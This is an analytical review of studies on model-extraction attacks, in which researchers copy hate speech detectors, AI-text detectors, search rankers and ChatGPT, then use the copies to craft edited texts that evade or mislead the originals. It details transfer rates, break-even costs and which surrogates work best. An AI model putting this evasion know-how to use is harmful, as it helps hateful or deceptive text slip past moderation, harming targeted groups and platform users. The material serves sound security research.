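Social media companies use hate speech detectors to find posts to block or send to a moderator, and AI developers use them to filter training data. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, copied three detectors that anyone could query, and sent the originals hateful texts altered to fool the copies. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the experiment a year later.

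Shen and colleagues attacked three detectors. Perspective, a Google service, scores comments for several kinds of abuse, including attacks on someone's identity. Moderation, an OpenAI service, checks text against OpenAI's usage policies. TweetHate is an open model from Cardiff NLP, a university research group, but Shen and colleagues treated it as a black box. OpenAI shut down the version of Moderation that they attacked, text-Moderation, in October 2025 and replaced it with omni-Moderation, according to its *Deprecations* page. Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, according to the *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it.

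### The copies and the attacked texts

Shen and colleagues started with 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups, written by six large language models. Three of the researchers labelled them and judged 3,641 hateful. The team kept all of these and added the same number of non-hateful texts. They used four-fifths of the total, about 5,826 texts, to train each copy and the other 1,456 or so to measure its agreement with the victim.

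They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on each victim's outputs, which gave six copies. Instead of the cross-entropy, they minimized the squared difference between the copy's output $s(x)$ and the victim's output $v(x)$, averaged over the $n$ training texts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(s(x_k) - v(x_k)\big)^2.$$

This loss works with either scores or labels. The paper states that the copy learned from the victim's "returned labels", but the attacker in its scenario also sees scores, so it is unclear whether the copies were trained on scores or only on labels.

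For the attack, the researchers picked 120 hateful texts that all three detectors had flagged. They used TextFooler to replace words in each text until the copy no longer flagged it, then sent the result to the victim. An attack succeeded only if the victim classified the hateful text as non-hateful.

The attacked texts came from the same dataset as the training texts, and Shen and colleagues do not say that they kept the two apart. If they chose the 120 attacked texts at random, about 96 would have been in the copy's training set, so the copy would have learned the victim's output for most of the attacked texts in their original form. This might raise the transfer rate above what an attacker would get with new texts, although a real attacker could include the texts they plan to alter among their training queries.

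### How often the altered texts passed

The table gives percentages. The last column is for a version of TextFooler that also uses the copy's gradients.

| Victim | Copy | Agreement | Copy fooled | Victim fooled | Victim fooled, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | RoBERTa | 95.5 | 99.2 | 47.1 | 48.7 |
| text-Moderation | RoBERTa | 93.6 | 95.6 | 32.7 | 37.2 |
| TweetHate | RoBERTa | 95.5 | 96.6 | 49.6 | 51.3 |
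| Perspective | BERT | 95.0 | 100.0 | 37.8 | 38.7 |
| text-Moderation | BERT | 93.3 | 100.0 | 25.4 | 25.7 |
| TweetHate | BERT | 93.3 | 98.3 | 20.8 | 21.0 |

The denominator is easier to work out here than in the experiment by He and colleagues. All the rates match whole numbers of successes out of 113 to 120 texts (49.6% is 59 out of 119), so they seem to cover every attacked text, including the few that failed to fool the copy. Counting only the texts that fooled the copy would raise the 49.6% to at most 51.3%.

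With so few texts, chance matters. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ texts, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which for 120 texts is 8.9 percentage points either way at a rate of 50% and 7.3 points at 20.8%. The results for the RoBERTa copies of Perspective and TweetHate are therefore indistinguishable. The gap of 28.8 points between the two copies of TweetHate is almost five standard errors if the two samples are treated as independent, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The gaps of 9.3 points on Perspective and 7.3 on text-Moderation could be.

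Using gradients improved the attack by 0.2 to 4.5 points, or 1.5 on average. In He and colleagues' experiment, the gradient-guided typo search did much better than TextFooler, but it also made a different kind of edit. Here TextFooler is run both with and without gradients, and the gain nearly disappears. An attacker with a copy seems to benefit mainly from querying it without limit, and much less from access to its internals.

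Shen and colleagues also trained RoBERTa copies on fewer texts. Against TweetHate, the transfer rate was 23.3% with 100 training texts, 47.1% with 4,000 and 49.6% with the full set of about 5,800. The copy trained on 100 texts also produced worse adversarial texts, which were less similar to the originals (0.838 against 0.873, where 1 means identical in meaning).

These rates don't show how much of the transfer is due to imitation, because Shen and colleagues tested neither an independent surrogate nor random word swaps. They could easily have trained an independent surrogate on the human labels they had for every text. Perspective's labels differed from the human ones on 17.9% of texts (compared with 5.5% for He and colleagues' news classifier), so this surrogate would have learned noticeably different answers from one trained to imitate Perspective.

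The copies learned many of Perspective's mistakes. The RoBERTa copy classified 84.1% of test texts correctly and gave the same label as Perspective on 95.5%. If Perspective was right on 82.1% of these texts, as it was on the full dataset, the copy repeated about 82% of Perspective's errors. Krishna and colleagues' sentiment copy repeated about 70% of its victim's errors. But these are errors on ordinary texts, and the copy may not share Perspective's weaknesses to altered ones.

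All three detectors may share some of those weaknesses. Shen and colleagues replaced words one at a time with a placeholder, measured how the score changed, and listed the 15 most influential words for each detector. Seven words appear on all three lists, and four of them name identity groups. A surrogate that had learned to rely on the same words could find the same weaknesses, whatever the source of its labels. However, the dataset was built around identity groups, so such words would be common in it and likely to appear on any detector's list.

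### The replication

Becker and colleagues trained new copies with the same settings and ran the attacks on three sets of 120 texts. The first was the original set, and the second was a new random sample from the original dataset. The third came from a new dataset they made with nine language models, including the original six, and they trained the copies for this set on that dataset. OpenAI's old detector was no longer available for the attacks, so they used omni-Moderation instead. The table gives transfer rates in percent for TextFooler without gradients.

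| Victim | Copy | Original study | Original texts, new copies | Fresh sample | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | RoBERTa | 47.1 | 40.3 | 43.3 | 32.5 |
| OpenAI's detector | RoBERTa | 32.7 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 40.2 |
| TweetHate | RoBERTa | 49.6 | 59.7 | 52.1 | 43.7 |
| Perspective | BERT | 37.8 | 42.0 | 34.2 | 35.0 |
| OpenAI's detector | BERT | 25.4 | 22.1 | 24.6 | 32.1 |
| TweetHate | BERT | 20.8 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 18.5 |
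| Average | | 35.6 | 35.3 | 34.2 | 33.7 |

The averages are stable, and between a fifth and three fifths of the texts crafted on a copy again fooled the victim. Individual rates changed much more. The rate for the RoBERTa copy of TweetHate rose from 49.6% to 59.7% on the same 120 texts. TextFooler run directly on TweetHate gave the same results in both studies (97.5% success with 207 queries per text), so the victim and the attack had not changed, and the difference came from the copy. Retraining it with a different random split of the data and different random choices during training was apparently enough to shift the transfer rate by ten points. The margin of error calculated above does not include this variation, so the real uncertainty about any one rate is larger than nine points.

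The gain from gradients was also unreliable. It averaged 3.3 points on the original texts, 0.5 on the fresh sample and 0.6 on the new dataset, and the gradient version did worse in five of the 18 comparisons. Becker and colleagues conclude that gradients slightly improve the attack.

Reducing the training data had broadly the same effect as in the original study. With small training sets, attacks on omni-Moderation transferred much less often than attacks on the other two detectors. As the training set shrank, the transfer rate for TweetHate fell more sharply on the fresh sample than on the original texts.

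### The sampling bias

A detector returns a score, and the researcher chooses the cut-off above which a text counts as hateful. Becker and colleagues found that the original study had used two cut-offs for text-Moderation. Shen and colleagues counted a text as flagged at a score of 0.055 when selecting the 120 texts, but as passing at any score below 0.37 when evaluating the attacks. A text with a score of 0.2, for example, would qualify for the sample and then pass without any changes. Six of the 120 texts (5%) fell between the two cut-offs. Texts from jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a language model's refusals, were also underrepresented. They made up 83% of the sample, compared with 95% of the texts it should have represented.

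On Becker and colleagues' fresh sample, direct query attacks on OpenAI's detector and TweetHate succeeded 6.2 percentage points less often on average than in the original test. They conclude that the original success rates were slightly too high and write that 5% of borderline texts could explain a shift of that size, but those texts would have too small an effect. If a direct attack works on 80% of the other texts, counting six borderline texts as automatic successes would raise the measured rate only to 81%. The published rates for text-Moderation also fit a total of 113 or 114 texts, which suggests that Shen and colleagues left out those six when calculating the rates. Direct attacks on Perspective, which had a single cut-off, also succeeded less often on the fresh sample. Chance, or the shortage of jailbroken texts, is a better explanation.

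The bias has little effect on how often attacks crafted on copies transfer. With copies made in the same way, the average transfer rate was 35.3% on the original texts and 34.2% on the fresh sample.

Becker and colleagues report that the accuracy of Perspective and omni-Moderation depended heavily on the exact cut-off score for flagging a text, because many texts get middling scores. A website that flags texts at a lower score would catch more of the altered ones but also raise more false alarms. The transfer rates therefore apply to these detectors at the researchers' chosen cut-offs, and do not measure how much hateful text would get past a website that has its own settings and human moderators.

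### Did OpenAI's newer detector do better?

On the original texts, omni-Moderation resisted most attacks a little better than text-Moderation had, with five of six direct attacks succeeding less often. The largest fall, from 95.5% to 82.5%, was for a version of TextFooler that cannot change words for identity groups. Unrestricted TextFooler succeeded slightly more often (99.1% against 97.4%), but it needed 310 queries per text instead of 222 and changed more words. The transfer rates fell by 5.3 points with the RoBERTa copy and by 3.3 with the BERT copy. Both falls are within the margin of error and smaller than the change that retraining alone produced for TweetHate.

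On the new dataset, the copies' adversarial texts fooled omni-Moderation 40.2% and 32.1% of the time, higher rates than the original study found for text-Moderation. Becker and colleagues suggest that OpenAI improved the detector on texts like the original ones, with less effect on others. If so, direct attacks should also have worked better on the new texts, but the six direct attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time on average with those texts, barely more than the 84.7% with the original ones. The copies trained on the new dataset may have been better surrogates, or the rise in their success rates may be partly chance (it is about two standard errors for the RoBERTa copy).

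The new results may also have been affected by labelling errors. The language model GPT-5-mini labelled the new dataset, and about a fifth of the texts it labelled hateful were not hateful according to human labels. Requiring all three detectors to flag a text would remove many of these errors, but some of the 120 new texts used in the attacks may still not have been hateful. Nobody attacked text-Moderation with the new texts, so the two OpenAI detectors can be compared fairly only on the original 120. On those texts, the improvement is real for some direct attacks but unproven for attacks crafted on an imitation model.

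### Agreement is a poor guide to transfer

Shen and colleagues write that the similarity between copy and victim "directly determines" the success of the attack. The six copies rank in the same order by agreement with their victims as by transfer rate, apart from ties, but very small differences in agreement go with large differences in transfer. The RoBERTa copy of TweetHate agreed with it on 95.5% of the 1,456 test texts and the BERT copy on 93.3%, a gap of about 32 texts, but their transfer rates were 49.6% and 20.8%. On Perspective, a difference of half a percentage point in agreement went with a difference of 9.3 points in transfer.

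In the replication, the order of the copies by agreement with their victims also matched their order by transfer rate less closely. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.97 in the original study, 0.72 for the new copies on the original texts, and 0.43 on the new dataset. With only six copies each time, none of these values is precise. On the original texts, the copy with the highest transfer rate (59.7%) had the third-highest agreement. On the new dataset, the copy with the highest agreement came fourth in transfer. The BERT copy of omni-Moderation agreed with it about equally often on the two datasets (92.4% and 92.1%), but its adversarial texts transferred 22.1% of the time on one and 32.1% on the other.

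One reason is that the copies' rates of agreement with their victims on ordinary texts range only from 92% to 96%. In the replication on the original texts, the three copies with agreement above 94% had transfer rates of 40% or more, and the three below 93% had rates under 28%. Agreement may therefore help distinguish good copies from bad ones, but it can't be used to rank the good ones.

The choice of public model predicts the TweetHate results better. The TweetHate detector is Cardiff NLP's *twitter-roberta-base-hate-latest*. According to its model card, it is a fine-tuned version of a Twitter model called twitter-roberta-base-2022-154m. The card for a sister model, *twitter-roberta-base-hate-latest-st*, describes a RoBERTa-base model trained on 154 million tweets. TweetHate is therefore itself a RoBERTa model. Shen and colleagues list it as one, even though they say the copy and victim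 in their scenario have different architectures.

In all four tests, the RoBERTa copy of TweetHate had a transfer rate 25 to 40 points higher than the BERT copy. On Perspective, the difference ranged from 2.5 points in favor of BERT to 9.3 in favor of RoBERTa, and on OpenAI's detectors RoBERTa led by 5 to 8 points. OpenAI built omni-Moderation on GPT-4o (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024), so neither copy is closely related to it. Shen and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's better imitation to its being the more powerful model. If greater power also explained the transfer rates, RoBERTa should have had a similar advantage against every victim. Similarity between the copy and the victim, perhaps through shared pretrained weights and vocabulary, fits the pattern better.

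Matching the victim's architecture might help an attacker as much as thousands of queries. Text crafted on a RoBERTa copy trained on only 100 of TweetHate's predictions fooled TweetHate 23.3% of the time, about as often as text crafted on a BERT copy trained on 5,826 (20.8%). Because the RoBERTa copy had so few predictions to learn from, much of its success probably came from RoBERTa itself and from TweetHate's fragility. A RoBERTa surrogate trained on 100 human labels would have tested this.

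The amount of editing is another possible cause. TextFooler changed 14.3% of the words to fool the RoBERTa copy of TweetHate and 12.2% to fool the BERT copy, and heavier edits should transfer more often. But on Perspective, it changed more words to fool the BERT copy (20.5%, against 18.9% for RoBERTa), and those texts transferred less often. Editing may explain part of the difference on TweetHate, but a gap of about two percentage points seems too small to explain all of it.

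### The cost of a copy and of a direct attack

When TextFooler attacked Perspective directly, it succeeded on 96.6% of texts, compared with 47.1% for texts crafted on the better copy, but it needed an average of 329 queries per text. Shen and colleagues contrast this with the "single interaction" that an attack through the copy requires. They also report that crafting a text on the copy took 2.8 seconds instead of 37.9. Neither comparison includes the roughly 5,826 queries needed to train the copy.

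The fair comparison is the number of queries per successful text. Let the direct attack use $q$ queries per text and succeed at rate $p_D$. Let the copy need $m$ training queries, with a transfer rate of $p_T$, and let the attacker send $n$ altered texts. The two methods cost the same when

$$\frac{q}{p_D} = \frac{m + n}{n\,p_T}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{m}{q\,p_T/p_D - 1}.$$

For Perspective and the RoBERTa copy, the direct attack costs $329/0.966 \approx 341$ queries per success, and $n = 5{,}826/(341 \times 0.471 - 1) \approx 37$. After 37 texts, the attacker with a copy has used 5,863 queries and has about 17 texts that pass. A direct attack would need about the same number of queries for 17 successes. Beyond that point, the copy is cheaper, at about two queries per additional success. The same calculation for the other victims gives these results:

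| Victim | Direct success rate | Direct queries per text | Break-even, RoBERTa copy | Break-even, BERT copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 96.6% | 329 | 37 texts | 46 texts |
| text-Moderation | 97.4% | 222 | 80 texts | 103 texts |
| TweetHate | 97.5% | 207 | 56 texts | 135 texts |

The margin of error on the 47.1% alone puts the break-even for Perspective anywhere from about 31 to 45 texts. The figure also rests on several assumptions:

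- Queries are the only cost. This is reasonable for omni-Moderation, which OpenAI provides free with a rate limit, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). But an attacker also has to collect thousands of suitable texts and train the copy.
- The attacker wants many texts to pass and doesn't care which. For one particular text, a single attempt from the copy is about half as likely to work as a direct attack.
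- The transfer rate stays the same for new texts, including texts that were not in the copy's training set.
- The owner doesn't change the detector. After an update, the attacker may have to pay for a new copy.
- The alternative is TextFooler. DeepWordBug needed only 126 queries per text on Perspective and succeeded 78.2% of the time, which would move the break-even to about 78 texts.

Texts altered using the copy of TweetHate trained on 100 texts transferred less than half as often as those made with the full copy, but the smaller copy would break even after only two or three altered texts. Training on thousands of texts would therefore make sense only for an attacker who plans to send many altered texts or can tolerate few failures.

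A rate limit makes the difference in time much larger than Shen and colleagues measured. Their direct attack must have sent more than eight requests per second to Perspective, whereas Becker and colleagues were limited to the free rate of one per second. At that rate, a direct TextFooler attack took 321 seconds per text. Labelling 5,826 training texts would take about 97 minutes, after which crafting each text on the RoBERTa copy took about four seconds. The break-even point stays about the same because the limit slows both methods equally, but direct attacks become impractical at a smaller scale.

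The calculation also assumes that the direct attacker sees the detector's scores, which TextFooler needs. Imitation should have a greater advantage against a website that only publishes or blocks a post, but neither study tested this.

### Whether the altered texts were still hateful

If an altered text is no longer hateful, the detector is right to let it pass. Shen and colleagues checked for this only in direct attacks. For each attack and victim, three of the researchers rated up to 30 sampled texts on whether they were still hateful and still targeted the same identity group. For TextFooler, 73.3% of the texts crafted on Perspective met both criteria, as did 92.6% on text-Moderation and 85.7% on TweetHate. Across the four attacks that edit words or letters, the range was 71.4% to 100%. An attack that had a language model rewrite the whole text kept the meaning only 35% to 44% of the time,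 so its success rates of 82% to 94% greatly overstate the danger.

Most of the failures came from replacing the name of the identity group, which was often the word that most influenced the detector. When Shen and colleagues prevented TextFooler from changing these names, 95% to 100% of the altered texts remained equally hateful, and direct attacks still succeeded 85.2% to 95.5% of the time. Direct attacks therefore do not need to destroy a text's meaning to succeed.

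Becker and colleagues repeated the check with ten texts per attack and victim. For TextFooler, eight of ten kept their meaning on Perspective, seven on omni-Moderation and nine on TweetHate. These samples are too small to confirm much, since eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

Neither study had people rate the texts crafted on copies, but other measures suggest that fewer of these kept their meaning. TextFooler changed 18.9% of the words when it attacked the RoBERTa copy of Perspective, compared with 11.9% when it attacked Perspective directly. The automatic similarity score was lower for the attack on the copy, at 0.797 against 0.874. The gap in words changed was slightly larger for text-Moderation (18.2% against 11.0%) and smaller for TweetHate (14.3% against 11.5%).

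If texts crafted on the RoBERTa copy of Perspective kept their meaning as often as the direct ones, about 35% of the attacked texts would both pass and remain hateful, instead of 47.1%. Even 35% may be too high, because a text that has lost its hateful meaning should pass any good detector, whether or not the detector shares the copy's weaknesses. Such texts are therefore likely to be more common among those that transferred than among all the texts crafted on the copy. Raters would have to judge the transferred texts to find out how many were real failures of the detector.

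## Experiments on text detectors, search rankers and question answering

Researchers have also used imitation models to attack detectors of AI-written text, which return a label; search rankers, which return an ordered list; and a chat model, which returns a written answer. The studies of detectors and rankers also tested surrogates that were not trained to imitate the victim. The experiments on hate speech detectors did not include this comparison.

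### Detectors of AI-written text

Many detectors of AI-written text are classifiers made by fine-tuning a language model such as RoBERTa to tell human texts from machine-written ones. In *GradEscape*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors they had trained from RoBERTa, GPT-2 and BERT on 12,000 texts each. The texts were news articles, answers to questions, research abstracts and Wikipedia introductions, and the machine-written half came from GPT-3.5 or older models. Before the attack, the detectors missed fewer than 2% of the machine-written texts.

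TextFooler searches for edits to one text at a time. Meng and colleagues instead train a small language model to rewrite any text it receives. Its training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{wording}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{meaning}} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detector}}.$$

The first two parts grow as the new text departs from the original's wording and meaning. The third shrinks as the detector becomes more confident that a human wrote the text. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how much the rewriter may change.

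Training the rewriter requires the detector's gradients, so an attacker without access to them needs a copy of the detector. The rewriter and the detector must also split text into the same tokens, because the rewriter passes its token probabilities directly to the detector. No ready-made rewriter used BERT's tokenizer, so Meng and colleagues built one from BERT, and it also achieved high evasion rates.

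The attack kept about 90% of its full-access evasion rate when it used 2,000 hard labels from the victim, a sixth of the number of texts in the victim's training set. On news, it evaded the victim almost every time. On answers to questions, results became less stable as the number of queries fell, perhaps because the imitation models overfitted. In the same study, TextFooler needed 500 to 700 queries per text, so 2,000 queries would cover only three or four direct attacks.

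Meng and colleagues also trained an independent surrogate on 12,000 texts from the same source as the victim's training data. They report results for this surrogate, a copy trained on 4,000 queries and random synonym swaps against two more advanced detectors, MPU and CheckGPT. MPU is designed to work better on short texts. CheckGPT keeps the weights of a public language model fixed and trains only a small network on top. The table gives the percentage of edited machine-written texts that each detector labelled human. All the methods kept a similar amount of the original wording.

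| Detector and texts | Random synonyms | Independent surrogate | Copy | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPU, news | 78.9 | 99.6 | 97.4 | 96.6 |
| MPU, answers | 17.1 | 30.0 | 36.6 | 76.6 |
| MPU, abstracts | 16.1 | 43.0 | 42.2 | 40.4 |
| MPU, Wikipedia | 46.7 | 47.2 | 56.8 | 61.6 |
| CheckGPT, news | 6.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| CheckGPT, answers | 56.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 70.4 |
| CheckGPT, abstracts | 50.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.8 |
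| CheckGPT, Wikipedia | 52.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.4 |

These figures give a rough estimate of how much imitation contributed. Random synonyms evaded MPU 39.7% of the time on average across the four kinds of text. The independent surrogate added 15.3 percentage points and imitation another 3.3, for a total of 58.3%. Against CheckGPT, both surrogates succeeded every time, so imitation could not improve the result.

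The comparison is imperfectly controlled because the independent surrogate was trained on three times as many texts as the copy, which may hide some of the benefit of imitation. Swapping synonyms is also a different kind of edit from rewriting. With one result per setting, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Still, as with He and colleagues' news classifier, a copy trained on hard labels from an accurate victim learns little that it would not learn from the true labels. The RoBERTa detector was right on 99.5% of the question-answering texts. If MPU was about as accurate, only about 20 of its labels for 4,000 such texts would be wrong.

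Meng and colleagues also attacked detectors trained on data from a different source than the attacker's. Evasion rates depended more on the attacker's dataset than on the victim's. The researchers attribute the detectors' weakness mainly to differences in style between the human and machine texts used for training, which any detector could learn to rely on.

Against CheckGPT, attacks with full access to the victim worked less well than attacks built on either surrogate. This is odd because the linear theory treats white-box damage as the upper limit for an edit of a given size. Meng and colleagues suggest that the fixed weights kept the surrogates from overfitting. If the surrogates also used CheckGPT's design, they would have shared most of its weights. Neither explanation shows why attacks using the victim's own gradients did worse.

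Imitation attacks can also work on victims that are not neural classifiers. GLTR counts words by how predictable they are to a language model and runs a logistic regression on the counts. Adversarial text crafted on a GPT-2 copy trained on 2,000 of GLTR's labels raised the average evasion rate from 11.8% to 61.6%, but Meng and colleagues did not test an independent surrogate against GLTR.

They also attacked the commercial detectors of Sapling and Scribbr, using 2,000 queries for each imitation model. Sapling's responses to test inputs were consistent with RoBERTa's tokenizer. Scribbr's matched none of the candidate tokenizers, but they used RoBERTa anyway. The table gives evasion rates in percent, and its fourth column shows the highest rate among four methods that learned nothing from the detector, including random synonym replacement.

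| Detector and texts | No edits | Random synonyms | Best method without a surrogate | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapling, answers | 0.0 | 8.0 | 39.7 | 44.8 |
| Sapling, Wikipedia | 2.6 | 39.2 | 46.2 | 57.8 |
| Scribbr, answers | 1.8 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 78.5 |
| Scribbr, abstracts | 0.8 | 52.0 | 56.4 | 65.8 |

The attack evaded Scribbr more often than it evaded Sapling, despite the tokenizer mismatch, but random synonyms alone achieved most of the evasion on Scribbr. The copy beat random synonyms by 37 and 19 points on Sapling, compared with 12 and 14 on Scribbr. A matching tokenizer may therefore have helped, although Scribbr was also easier to evade, which left less room for improvement. The copy gained only 5 to 12 points over the best method that used no surrogate. Scribbr has since updated its detector.

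GPT-4o rated the change in meaning after rewriting as major for 7% of news articles and 33% of abstracts. When rewriting changes the meaning of hate speech, the victim classifier's new label can be correct. A garbled abstract is still machine-written, so the detector is still wrong, but the text is less useful to the attacker.

### Search rankers

A search engine often finds candidate passages with a fast method and then reorders them with a neural ranker. The ranker gives each passage a relevance score, but the user sees only the order. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) copied two public rankers, BERT-Large and MiniLM, using only their ordered lists.

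One list yields many training examples. If the victim ranks passage A above B and B above C, the attacker has three pairs: A above B, A above C and B above C. For each pair, the copy scores both passages, and training minimizes a loss equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}},$$

where $s_i$ is the copy's score for the passage that the victim ranked higher and $s_j$ its score for the other one. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the copy puts the right passage ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it puts the wrong one ahead by 2.

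For each search query, Liu and colleagues used the victim's top 25 passages and four others, which make 406 pairs. They collected about 2.7 million pairs from 6,980 queries. The pairs are not independent, since the order of one pair often follows from the others. An ordering of 29 passages carries at most $\log_2(29!) \approx 103$ bits, which is still far more than the single bit in a human-or-machine label.

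The copy of MiniLM shared 77.0% of its top ten passages with its victim, and the copy of BERT-Large shared 71.3%. This is roughly what two similar rankers would share anyway. Liu and colleagues report an overlap of 75.3% between two rankers that differed only in their random seed. (Their notes on the results also imply that 75.3% is the overlap between BERT-Large and a ranker that never imitated it. If so, that ranker agreed with BERT-Large more than the copy did.)

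The attack targeted the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages for each of 100 search queries. It used the copy's gradients to find a six-word phrase to add to the front of each passage, favouring phrases that read fluently and fitted the passage. The researchers then tested the phrases from each copy on both victims.

| Victim | Surrogate | Top-ten overlap | Average rise | In top 50 | In top 100 |
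|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | Copy of MiniLM | 77.0% | 373 places | 10.2% | 15.2% |
| MiniLM | Copy of BERT-Large | 68.4% | 269 places | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| MiniLM | Ranker that never imitated | not reported | not reported | 2.4% | not reported |
| BERT-Large | Copy of BERT-Large | 71.3% | 417 places | 14.4% | 21.6% |
| BERT-Large | Copy of MiniLM | 68.6% | 316 places | 13.2% | 19.4% |

Over 92% of the passages rose in the ranking when the phrase came from a copy of the same victim. This is a weak measure of success because a passage at the bottom of a list can hardly fall. HotFlip, run on the same copy, lifted 75% of passages on MiniLM, but by an average of only 12 places, and brought none into the top 100.

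Imitation seems to account for most of the transfer to MiniLM. Of the passages crafted on a copy of MiniLM, 10.2% reached the top 50, compared with 2.4% of those crafted on a ranker trained on human relevance labels. With 500 passages in each test, the 7.8-point gap is about five standard errors. However, the copy was also trained on different data, consisting of close comparisons between passages near the top of the list, which might make any ranker a better surrogate.

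Testing each copy on the other victim helps rule this out. The copy of BERT-Large also learned from such comparisons, but it put only 3.8% of passages in MiniLM's top 50. Much of the advantage of MiniLM's copy therefore seems specific to MiniLM. On BERT-Large, the two copies did almost equally well, and the difference of 2.2 points in the top 100 could be chance. On average, the copies put 18.4% of passages in their own victim's top 100 and 12.7% in the other victim's. One copy being a better surrogate in general wouldn't bias this comparison.

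Agreement follows the same pattern. MiniLM's own copy agreed with MiniLM 8.6 points more than the other copy did, while BERT-Large's own copy led by only 2.7 points. Imitation therefore increased transfer mainly where it increased agreement. Two victims are too few to establish a rule, especially since small differences in agreement predicted transfer poorly for hate speech detectors.

An attacker who cares only about rank does not need a copy of the ranker. Pasting the search query into the passage put about 90% of passages in the top 100 of either ranker. A copy helps hide the manipulation. Human judges considered 70% of the phrases crafted on the copy normal in context, compared with 10% of the pasted queries. Without the constraints on fluency and fit, phrases crafted on the copy put 33.4% of passages in MiniLM's top 100, but judges found only 12% of those phrases normal.

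### Question answering

In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) copied how ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, a now outdated OpenAI model, answers questions about a passage. They used SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a phrase from the passage. The model gave usable answers to 83,335 of about 100,000 questions. Collecting them took 48 hours and cost $50. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on 76,130 of these answers and kept 7,205 for testing.

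The copy gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time. It was about as accurate, matching SQuAD's answers exactly on 75% of questions, compared with 74% for ChatGPT.

Birch and colleagues then adapted AddSent, an attack that adds a misleading sentence to the passage. In their example, a passage contains a prediction about the Amazon forest by the Woods Hole Research Center. The added sentence attributes a similar prediction about the "Bezos forest" to "Stark Industries". Both ChatGPT and the copy answered "Stark Industries" when asked who made the prediction about the Amazon.

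The original attack succeeded 26% of the time on ChatGPT and 28% on the copy. Birch and colleagues generated more varied passages, selected those that worked best on the copy, and sent 7,205 of them to ChatGPT. They report that this increased attack success by 11% on ChatGPT and 26% on the copy.

They do not state whether the 11% is relative or in percentage points. A relative gain would raise the success rate on ChatGPT from 26% to about 29%, and a gain in points would raise it to 37%. Their bar chart suggests points, because its scale runs to 70% and a gain of 26 points would bring the copy to 54%, while a relative gain of 26% would bring it only to about 35%.

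The starting rate of 26% is also hard to interpret, because ChatGPT's answers failed to match SQuAD's exactly on 26% of ordinary questions. If Birch and colleagues counted every inexact answer as a successful attack, the original attack may have had no effect on ChatGPT. The matching rates could be a coincidence, but they don't explain how they judged success or whether they removed questions that ChatGPT already got wrong.

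The 11% figure compares selected attack passages with the original attack. Any question-answering model could have selected those passages, so the figure also does not measure the benefit of imitation. Birch and colleagues had trained suitable independent surrogates on SQuAD's own answers, but they do not report using one to choose passages for ChatGPT.

Their chart includes a victim model that had never learned from ChatGPT. The improved attack raised success by 26.89% on that model, 26.08% on the copy and 11.01% on ChatGPT. If all three models received the passages selected on the copy, those passages worked as well on the first model as on the copy itself. In that case, the passages would have exploited weaknesses common to small models trained on SQuAD, only some of which ChatGPT shared.

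An earlier study, *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks* (2020), copied BERT question-answering models using artificial questions. Copying worked much worse when the victim could reply that the passage contained no answer. The victim then returned nothing useful for most random questions, and the copy scored only 57.9 F1.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested Model Leeching with 1,000 queries on six tasks. The copied model scored 61.05% on average, but its wording hardly resembled the victim's, with similarity scores below 0.1. According to the paper, this is because the copy was trained only on the extracted answer instead of the full response. A copy can therefore solve the same tasks without behaving much like the victim, so its accuracy is a poor guide to whether attacks will transfer. *JudgeStealer* (2026) extends copying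 to chat models that evaluate other models' answers.

### Classifiers whose labels change

Some classifiers might give one text several labels, such as "joy", "surprise" and "love", and another text only one, such as "anger". Wang and colleagues applied their clustering attack to three such emotion classifiers, built on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. The surrogate learned clusters from 50 texts, as in their attack on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the varying number of labels is not a problem.

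An ordinary success rate does not suit these victims, because an attack may remove only some of the labels. Wang and colleagues instead measure the share of original labels that disappear. For original labels $Y$ and new labels $Y'$, the score for one text is

$$1 - \frac{|Y \cap Y'|}{|Y|}.$$

The score is the percentage of a text's original labels that the victim classifier no longer outputs after the attack. If "joy, surprise, love" becomes "joy, anger", two of the three original labels are gone and the score is 67%. If the victim keeps all three and adds "anger", the score is 0%, even though the output is now wrong. An average of 40% could mean that 40% of texts lost every label and the rest lost none, or that every text lost 40% of its labels.

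The table gives average scores in percent. The last column gives the best result among ten attacks that queried the victim directly, some of which also used its probabilities or gradients.

| Texts and victim | One version | Five versions | Best direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter messages, BERT | 42.3 | 67.3 | 34.1 |
| Twitter messages, DistilBERT | 52.9 | 76.3 | 39.0 |
| Twitter messages, RoBERTa | 41.6 | 66.2 | 33.7 |
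| Film reviews, BERT | 32.1 | 50.8 | 28.3 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 46.1 | 69.7 | 37.6 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 29.3 | 43.3 | 28.4 |

With a single altered version of each text, the surrogate attack did better than every direct attack. But the direct attacks were designed for classifiers that give each text one label. According to Wang and colleagues, they stop when the most probable label changes, which can leave the other labels in place. The comparison therefore shows that these older attacks suit this task poorly, not that a surrogate is better than direct access.

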